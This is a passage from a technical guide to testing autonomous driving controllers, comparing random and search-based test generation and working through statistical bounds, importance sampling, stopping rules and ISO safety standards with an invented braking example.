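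In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 four-hour campaigns per method on each of three routes. They found a software setting that made random testing rely on calculated distances instead of the simulator's collision sensors. In many collisions, the calculated distance stayed slightly above zero, so the software recorded no violation. MORLOT didn't have this problem because its code corrected the distance whenever a sensor detected a collision.

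| Average violations per campaign | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight route | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, there was no significant difference between MORLOT and random testing.

Giamattei and colleagues then tried a more capable learning algorithm whose only goal was to make the car hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes but fewer on the left turn. There it learned to bring the vehicles closer without a collision, because its reward rose as the distance fell. A tester who compared the methods by average distance on that route would have preferred the learning algorithm, even though it caused fewer collisions.

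### Simulators that give different results for the same test

Repeating a comparison in simulation doesn't remove all the noise. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* cites a study by Amini and colleagues, who reran identical driving tests in several configurations. Between 4% and 68% of the tests showed soft flakiness, meaning their scores changed. In some configurations, up to 74% showed hard flakiness, meaning their pass-or-fail verdicts changed. Rerunning the tests also changed the number of failures that randomised methods appeared to find.

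Other estimates vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes those tests from its dataset. Excluding them makes a comparison tidier but could also hide a real fault that depends on timing.

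Flaky tests can inflate the number of failures a guided search finds. Suppose a test near the failure boundary fails in 10% of its runs. A search that runs 100 slight variations of it will record about ten failures, while a random campaign may never run a similar test. The tester should therefore repeat every reported failure the same number of times for both methods and count those repeats against each method's budget. Alternating the campaigns on the same computer also helps, because a change in processor load can alter the simulator's timing.

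*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in more than one simulator and giving priority to failures that the simulators agree on. This makes the reported failures more reliable, but a failure that only the more accurate simulator can reproduce would get a lower priority.

### Comparing two sets of campaigns

Suppose that a tester runs five simulated campaigns with each method and converts the runs to bench hours.

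| Method | Hours to first confirmed failure |
|---|---|
| Ranked | 8, 12, 15, 22, 60 |
| Random | 20, 35, 48, 70, none within 100 |

The Vargha–Delaney effect size here is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked campaign is faster than a randomly chosen campaign from the other group. The ranked campaign is faster in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the effect size is 21/25 = 0.84. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither method tends to be faster, and researchers usually call anything above 0.71 a large effect.

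The Mann–Whitney test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least this large. The ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 24 of those splits are at least as one-sided as the observed one, in either direction. This gives a p-value of 24/252, about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect looks large, but five campaigns per method are too few to rule out luck. With twenty per method and the same effect size, the p-value would be about 0.0002.

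Both calculations use only the order of the results, so the campaign that found nothing comes last. If two campaigns from different groups both find nothing, they tie, and each method gets half a point for that pair. The tester should keep empty campaigns in the comparison. Otherwise, a method that found a failure after 5 hours in one campaign and nothing in the other four would average 5 hours, better than either method in the table. The tester should also report how many campaigns succeeded, along with the median time, which is 15 hours for the ranked campaigns and 48 for the random ones. If nearly every campaign finds nothing, the tester needs easier planted defects or a different measure, such as the lowest margin.

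Averages can also mislead when every campaign succeeds. Lin and colleagues compared their own method, Prior Random Testing, with a search method called QD on a simulated walking robot. On average, QD needed 1,789 tests to find a failure, and Prior Random Testing needed 525. But the effect size was only 0.59 and the p-value was 0.17, probably because a few very long campaigns raised QD's average.

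### Random testing against Pareto search

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) asked whether guided search finds the full range of failures. They tested an industrial system that parks a car automatically and a neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

In the parking simulation, a hidden pedestrian steps in front of the car. The tester can vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. A test fails if the car gets too close while moving too fast. For the digits, the tester alters the strokes of a handwritten 5 until the network confidently reads it as another digit. The researchers defined failure in three increasingly strict ways for each system.

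The search methods try to improve two scores at once. For parking, these are the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed when that distance is smallest. A test is Pareto-optimal if no other test is better on one score without being worse on the other. The study used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II and a swarm method called OMOPSO, which moves a group of candidate tests through the input space, guided partly by the best results so far. The study compared both with random testing in ten runs each, allowing 2,000 tests per parking run and 1,000 per digit run.

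To measure coverage, the researchers first ran a grid of tests across the whole input space and kept the failures as a reference set. For parking, the grid had 15,625 tests, of which 558 failed under the loosest definition and 62 under the strictest. The coverage score is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure the method found:

CID = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n

A lower score is better. Suppose a single input, scaled from 0 to 1, causes reference failures at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. One method finds six failures, all between 0.8 and 0.9, including both ends. Its distances are 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0, so it scores 0.325. Another method finds only two failures, at 0.15 and 0.85, but scores 0.05.

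The parking results show the same pattern.

| Average coverage score (lower is better) | Loosest definition | Middle definition | Strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| NSGA-II with diversification | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |

In one run under the loosest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but random testing's failures were spread more widely over the reference set. Random testing also covered the digit failures better than any of the search methods.

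Sorokin and colleagues explain this geometrically. With two scores, the Pareto-optimal results form a curve, while the failures fill an area. As a search improves, its tests move towards the curve and leave most of the area unexplored. In the parking example, the tests concentrate on the closest and fastest encounters, and few cover milder failures, which may have other causes. This argument alone isn't conclusive, because a curve can pass close to every point in a narrow area, and the study also counted failures found before the search reached the curve. The clustering in the study's results is better evidence.

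The researchers then diversified NSGA-II by rewarding tests that were far from earlier ones and replacing some of the worst tests in each generation with random ones. On average, this closed about half the gap to random testing, but the search still did no better than random testing under any definition.

Under the strictest parking definition, the difference between random testing and plain NSGA-II is not significant (p = 0.084). However, the published p-values match those of a paired test, which isn't appropriate if the runs were independent. Judging by the effect size, a Mann–Whitney test would give a p-value of about 0.04, so random testing may have had a real advantage there too. The diversified version was much closer to random testing under that definition, and the difference could easily be chance.

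### One severe failure or all of them

Sorokin and colleagues point out that finding a single failure quickly is a different aim from covering all of them. Under the strictest definition of a parking failure, NSGA-II took an average of 3.4 generations of 40 tests to find its first failure, while random testing took 10. The figures for the loosest definition, 1.5 and 5, are harder to believe. About 3.6% of the grid fails under that definition, so 40 random tests have a 77% chance of including a failure, and random testing should usually succeed in the first or second generation.

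For the hypothetical car, a fast search is the better choice if one collision is enough to stop the release. Coverage matters more if engineers need to find every cause before redesigning the controller. The coverage score ignores severity, so a small region of fatal collisions affects it less than a large region of minor ones.

Conditions in this study also favoured random testing. The parking task had only three inputs, and 0.4% of the grid failed even under the strictest definition of failure. If only 0.01% of tests failed, 2,000 random tests would have an 18% chance of finding any failure.

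### Later results

Studies from 2026 are divided. They mostly sort failures into clusters and count how many clusters each method reaches. Counting clusters can't reveal a kind of failure that every method missed, whereas a complete grid can.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) partly supports the 2024 result. Its diversified search covered 78% of the clusters on average, the same as random testing, but found substantially more failures. By contrast, in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), guided search covered up to 3.6 times as many clusters as random testing when the models had to describe a scene inside a car. The two methods had similar coverage when the models had to answer questions about the scene. Neither study tested a controller in a closed loop.

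*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) found that guided search raised the share of perturbations that caused failures from 9.9% to 26.3% for one model and from 1.5% to 10.4% for the most robust one. The search found more failures, but these figures don't show whether it found more kinds of failure.

More accurate guidance can even reduce variety. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the surroundings to choose 50 tests for a simulator. It generally reached more clusters than the methods it was compared with, except in a genetic search on a simulated small car, where less accurate models reached more. The researchers suspect that the accurate model kept the search close to one crash, while the less accurate models' errors helped it move away.

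There is a theoretical reason to expect such mixed results. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots*, proved that if a tester knows nothing about a system, every order of the same tests is equally efficient on average. The proof treats all possible behaviours as equally likely, including those where the result of a 1.9 m range error does not help predict the result of a 2 m error. Real controllers are usually more regular than that, so a ranking can help, but only if its assumptions fit the system.

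Lin and colleagues found both outcomes in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. Every passing test earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide a search for failures. Three methods that used it needed between 1,617 and 2,341 tests on average to find a failure, while random testing needed 492. Prior Random Testing, which was based on the assumption that the controller was most likely to fail at the extreme starting positions and speeds, needed 63.

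## When to stop and what the results support

The tester can stop the invented campaign when its 300 runs are used up, when new failures are so rare that more runs seem wasteful, or when the results meet a safety target the team set in advance. Of these, only meeting the safety target can support a claim about how often the car fails.

Running out of budget gives no information about the car, because a laboratory with more money would have kept testing the same car. A shortage of new failures may reflect the search more than the car, since a search stuck near one collision also stops finding others. A target supports a claim if it gives a failure rate, a confidence level and the conditions from which the tester will draw runs at random, such as "fewer than 5% of approaches in heavy spray end in contact, with 95% confidence".

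The plan also has to set the number of runs in advance. Suppose the target is a failure rate below 1%, and the plan requires 299 random runs without a failure. One run fails, so the team extends the campaign to 473 runs, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one failure from the start. A car that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the original plan and a 2.6% chance of failing it but passing after the extension, so the confidence is about 92% rather than 95%.

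### Sixty runs without a failure

If a car fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random runs, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bench time at 20 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
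| 3 million | 0.0001% | 114 years |

A car that fails in 4.9% of runs would pass all 60 runs about one time in 20. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 7.7%.

These bounds hold only for the distribution the tester sampled. In the braking example, a range error and a late command together cause a collision in one-eighth of cases if the tester draws both uniformly up to their limits. Suppose the errors on the road follow normal distributions around zero, with standard deviations of 1 m and 0.05 s, cut off at the limits. The same car would then collide in about 0.5% of cases, because large errors in the harmful direction would be rare.

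For a claim about ordinary driving, the tester should draw runs in proportion to how often their conditions occur. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do this for neural networks in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, where they divide the inputs into small regions and weight the robustness of each region by that region's probability in use. They also warn that a tester can waste the budget on adversarial inputs that the network will very rarely meet.

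The 60 random runs reserved for checking the ranking come from an even narrower distribution, because the tester redraws any case with a predicted margin below 1 m. If only the speed error, the delay and the range error matter, about 12% of the permitted combinations remain. If all 60 runs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 4.9% of those remaining cases fail. The runs give no bound for the other 88%, most of which the tester already expects to end in a collision.

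The formula does not apply to runs chosen by a search. Each of the 144 search runs depended on earlier results, so they are not independent draws from any fixed distribution, and the 2.1% that the formula would give for them is not valid. If a search kept altering only one of two redundant range sensors, the system could pass all 144 runs.

### Correcting for deliberate oversampling

Random runs are inefficient when failures are rare. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 0.001 to within 1% of its value takes about 10 million runs. With a small sample, the tester will usually see no failures and estimate a rate of zero. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes this underestimation as dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

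Importance sampling lets the tester run dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × [I(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + I(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is the probability of its input on the road, and q(xᵢ) is the probability of that input in the test plan. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. In another invented example, heavy spray occurs in 1% of approaches, but the tester gives it half of 60 runs.

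| Conditions | Share on the road | Share of test runs | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spray | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 30 | 6 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 30 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate on the road is 6 × 0.02/60 = 0.2%, although 10% of the test runs failed. Sixty runs drawn in the proportions found on the road would have had only an 11% chance of including any failure.

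The 0.2% estimate looks more precise than it is. One failure in the other conditions would have raised it to 3.5%. Thirty passes in those conditions are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, whereas 60 passes in road proportions would have given an overall bound of 4.9%. The tester has learned a lot about spray but knows less about everything else than road proportions would have shown. That is worthwhile only if other evidence, such as long experience on the road, already covers the ordinary conditions.

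The method underestimates the failure rate if the test plan leaves out a failure region. Suppose that in 2% of approaches, low sun blinds the camera and the car always crashes, but the tester never runs low sun. The true failure rate is about 2.2%, yet the estimate stays at 0.2% because there are no low-sun runs to weight. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) therefore requires the test distribution to have the same support as the real one, meaning it can produce every input that the road can.

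Giving low sun a tiny share of the runs hardly helps. With a share of 0.1%, there is a 94% chance that none of the 60 runs includes it. If one does, its weight is 0.02/0.001 = 20, and that single crash adds 33 percentage points to the estimate. It is safer to draw half of the runs in road proportions and oversample dangerous conditions only in the other half. Then q is never less than half of p, so no weight can exceed 2. Even so, the 30 runs drawn in road proportions have only a 45% chance of including low sun.

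A search that found one collision is a poor guide to where else to oversample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common falsification methods usually cover a limited part of the failure space. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that an efficient test distribution often needs several peaks. For the invented car, the distribution would need one peak for late braking and another for cases where the controller relies on the camera when it shouldn't.

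Failure probability is harder to estimate when inputs change over time. Suppose the tester doubles the chance of a disturbance at each of 20 steps. The weights multiply, so a run with a disturbance at every step has a weight of about one in a million, and a few runs with much larger weights can determine the whole estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the oversampling to the system's state at each step. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the older methods on four test systems.

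Even a large reduction in samples can leave too many runs for a hardware bench. Arief and colleagues needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%. At a failure rate of 0.001, plain sampling needs about 100,000 runs for that accuracy. The same reduction would leave about 2,300 runs, nearly eight times the hypothetical budget.

### Behaviours seen only once

A tester can judge whether new failures have become rare by counting the behaviours that have appeared only once. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, where each test is a captured animal and each behaviour is a species. Finding many species only once suggests that others remain unseen, while common species reveal almost nothing about them. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the calculation to Alan Turing and I.J. Good's work breaking German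 naval codes.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n runs. Suppose the controller's logs from 60 random runs contain nine different sequences of events, three of which appear only once. The estimate is 3/60 = 5%. A new kind of failure is also a new behaviour, provided that the logs distinguish it from the old ones, so the chance that the next run reveals one should be no higher than that.

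A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many behaviours have not yet been seen. If two of the nine sequences appeared exactly twice, it gives (59/60) × 3²/(2 × 2), or about two. Böhme used the same formula on a week of fuzzing of libjpeg-turbo, software that decodes images. The fuzzer had covered an estimated 77.6% of program paths after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after a week. None of the week's 973 million inputs caused a crash, and a tester could reasonably have moved on after the first day.

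The simple estimate becomes far too high when each run shows many behaviours at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run enters a rarely used part of a program and executes about 1,000 new pieces of code. This raises the number of pieces seen only once to 1,021, and dividing that by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In their experiments, a tester who stopped at a fixed threshold would have wasted about seven times as much testing with the simple estimate as with the new one.

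An estimate that is too high only wastes time, but adaptive search can make the estimate too low. Suppose that after the 60 random runs, the tester runs one slight variation of each of the three tests that produced the unique sequences, and each sequence appears a second time. Then f₁ falls to zero and the estimate after 63 runs is 0%, although the tester has explored almost nothing new.

In 2018, Böhme tested the estimators on six programs with an adaptive fuzzer and found that this bias was fairly small and shrank as testing continued. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that the usual estimators systematically and substantially understated the risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as an adaptive search learns. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when meeting the allowable risk actually required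 a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

For the invented campaign, the tester should calculate f₁/n from the 60 random runs alone and treat it as a rough guide. If the logs recorded only "pass" and all 60 runs passed, f₁ and the estimate would both be zero, although a failure rate of 4.9% would still be plausible. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same behaviour, which a noisy bench does not guarantee.

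A fall in the rate of new behaviours is still a good reason to move the remaining runs to another input or search method. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping a fuzzer when it covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. A hardware bench needs a rule that allows more time, such as reviewing the search after 20 runs without a new sequence in the logs.

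### An attacker needs only one failure

Passing any number of random tests does not give the probability of a collision under attack, because a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker can choose the same input every time. If one input combination in a million makes the car crash, an attacker who finds it can use it on every car with that controller.

The tester can make a claim about effort instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests estimating the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed. The estimate assumes that the attacker has no more resources than the assessor had and that the attacker's tool is no more efficient.

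One search campaign without a failure supports very little, even on those terms. Its runs are not independent, so the whole campaign counts as a single trial. With n = 1, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that an identical new campaign would find a failure. Twenty independent campaigns without a failure lower the bound to 14%. At one second per run, 20 campaigns of 274 runs take about an hour and a half in simulation. The results show only how hard it is to find a failure in the simulator.

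An attacker may also have more time, since anyone who buys the car can test it for more than the laboratory's 100 hours within a week. The tester should therefore state the number of runs, the search method and the information the search could use, so that readers can compare the testing effort with a realistic attacker's.

A worst-case claim is stronger because it does not depend on who chooses the input. With a stopping reserve of 5 m, for example, the invented car has a margin of at least 1 m for every permitted combination of range error and delay. This result comes from the braking formula, so it holds only as far as the formula describes the real car. It also depends on the camera check and the backup line that enforce the limits, so the tester should try to defeat both. The threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 has to cover attacks that bypass them.

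### What the standards ask for

The applicable standard depends on the cause of the disturbance. A wrong range reading falls mainly under ISO 26262 if failed electronics caused it, ISO 21448 if heavy spray did, and ISO/SAE 21434 if a laser attack did. One bench run can provide evidence about all three causes, but a probability based on road conditions does not apply to a laser attack.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a sensor that works as designed but gives bad readings in spray. It includes emergency intervention systems and excludes cybersecurity threats.

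Under the standard, manufacturers are to specify acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and define a strategy for verification and validation. The standard treats the risk from known hazardous scenarios separately from the risk from unknown ones, and also covers the recommendation for release and monitoring on the road. In the invented campaign, the confirmed collisions and their re-tests would be evidence about known scenarios, and the random runs about unknown ones. The team can also use an acceptance criterion as the safety target for stopping, if it turns the criterion into a rate and a distribution that it can test.

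According to ISO's project record, the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition remains the published one until the second appears.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts that use artificial intelligence, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles. It focuses on a project-specific assurance argument, a reasoned case that connects the evidence to a safety claim. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses vary too much and the technology changes too quickly.

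A bound of 4.9% could be one piece of that evidence, but no fixed number of runs would satisfy the specification. It covers quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and both virtual and physical tests. It also covers re-validation after retraining, so results from the old network cannot be assumed to hold for the new one. ISO marked this specification for revision in February 2026.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies a system by what the AI does and by how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. For the simplest technology class, a standard such as ISO 26262 may be enough by itself. A tester outside the car industry can use this classification to decide whether ordinary safety evidence is enough or whether the learned parts need an additional argument.

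### A checklist for the assessor

An assessor who did not run the campaign needs the records behind the conclusions.

| Subject | Records to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The limit for each input, its source and the date of every change | The team narrowed a limit after a collision |
| Budget | Runs and hours for each stage, including failed set-ups | The totals do not match the bench's own log |
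| Ranking evidence | The screening margins and any comparison with random testing | The team tested a low-ranked input at only one level |
| Untested inputs | Inputs, combinations and operating conditions left out, with reasons | The list contains single inputs but no pairs |
| Random reserve | The distribution, the random seed and the rule for redrawing cases | Somebody replaced draws by hand |
| All failures | Every run with a margin of zero or less, including suspected bench faults | The team dismissed a collision as noise without repeating it |
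| Fixes and re-tests | The software version for every run and the tests repeated after each change | One total combines results from two versions |

A quick way to check for missing runs is to pick ten run numbers from the bench log and look for them in the results. Any missing runs should be explained, even if all the reported runs are correct.

The assessor should also ask about campaigns that the team did not report. A car that fails in 4.9% of runs has a 5% chance of passing every run in a campaign of 60 random runs. If the team ran three such campaigns and reported only the best, the chance that the reported campaign shows no failures rises to 14%.

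### Two claims from the same 300 runs

Suppose the search in the invented campaign found the collision caused by a range error and a late brake command, and the 60 random runs produced no failure. Confirming the collision took 15 runs. Engineers then raised the stopping reserve from 3 m to 5 m, and the tester used the last 16 runs on the repaired controller. Ten runs repeated the range error and late brake command at full strength, and all ten passed with an average margin of 1 m. The other six also included a speed reading that was 1 m/s too low, and all six ended in a collision.

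These results support a modest claim:

On the bench, at 20 m/s on a dry road with a stopped obstacle, the repaired controller passed all ten runs with a 2 m range error and a 0.1 s brake delay. It failed all six runs that also had a speed reading 1 m/s too low. Before the repair, 60 random runs with predicted margins of at least 1 m produced no failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate for runs drawn that way.

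The claim is useful because engineers learn from it that the repair works for one pair of errors and that a dangerous combination remains. The evidence for the repair is still limited, since ten passes alone are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. If the margins of single runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the average margin of 1 m suggests a rate nearer 2%.

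The same campaign might also tempt the team to write:

> After 300 tests and a successful repair, we are 95% confident that the car will collide in fewer than 1% of emergencies, including those caused by an attacker.

The 1% comes from entering 300 into a formula that assumes random runs without a failure, but the tester chose 240 of the runs deliberately, and several of them failed. The 60 random runs were drawn from a restricted part of the permitted range, not from emergencies on the road, and they tested the controller before its repair. Six runs also showed that the repaired controller still crashes when three permitted errors occur together, which an attacker might be able to arrange.

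The team would need at least 299 new random runs of the repaired controller, all without a failure, to support the 1% figure for ordinary emergencies. These runs would have to match the mix of emergencies seen on the road, and they would take almost 100 more hours on the bench. No number of random runs would justify the claim about an attacker, so the team should remove it.
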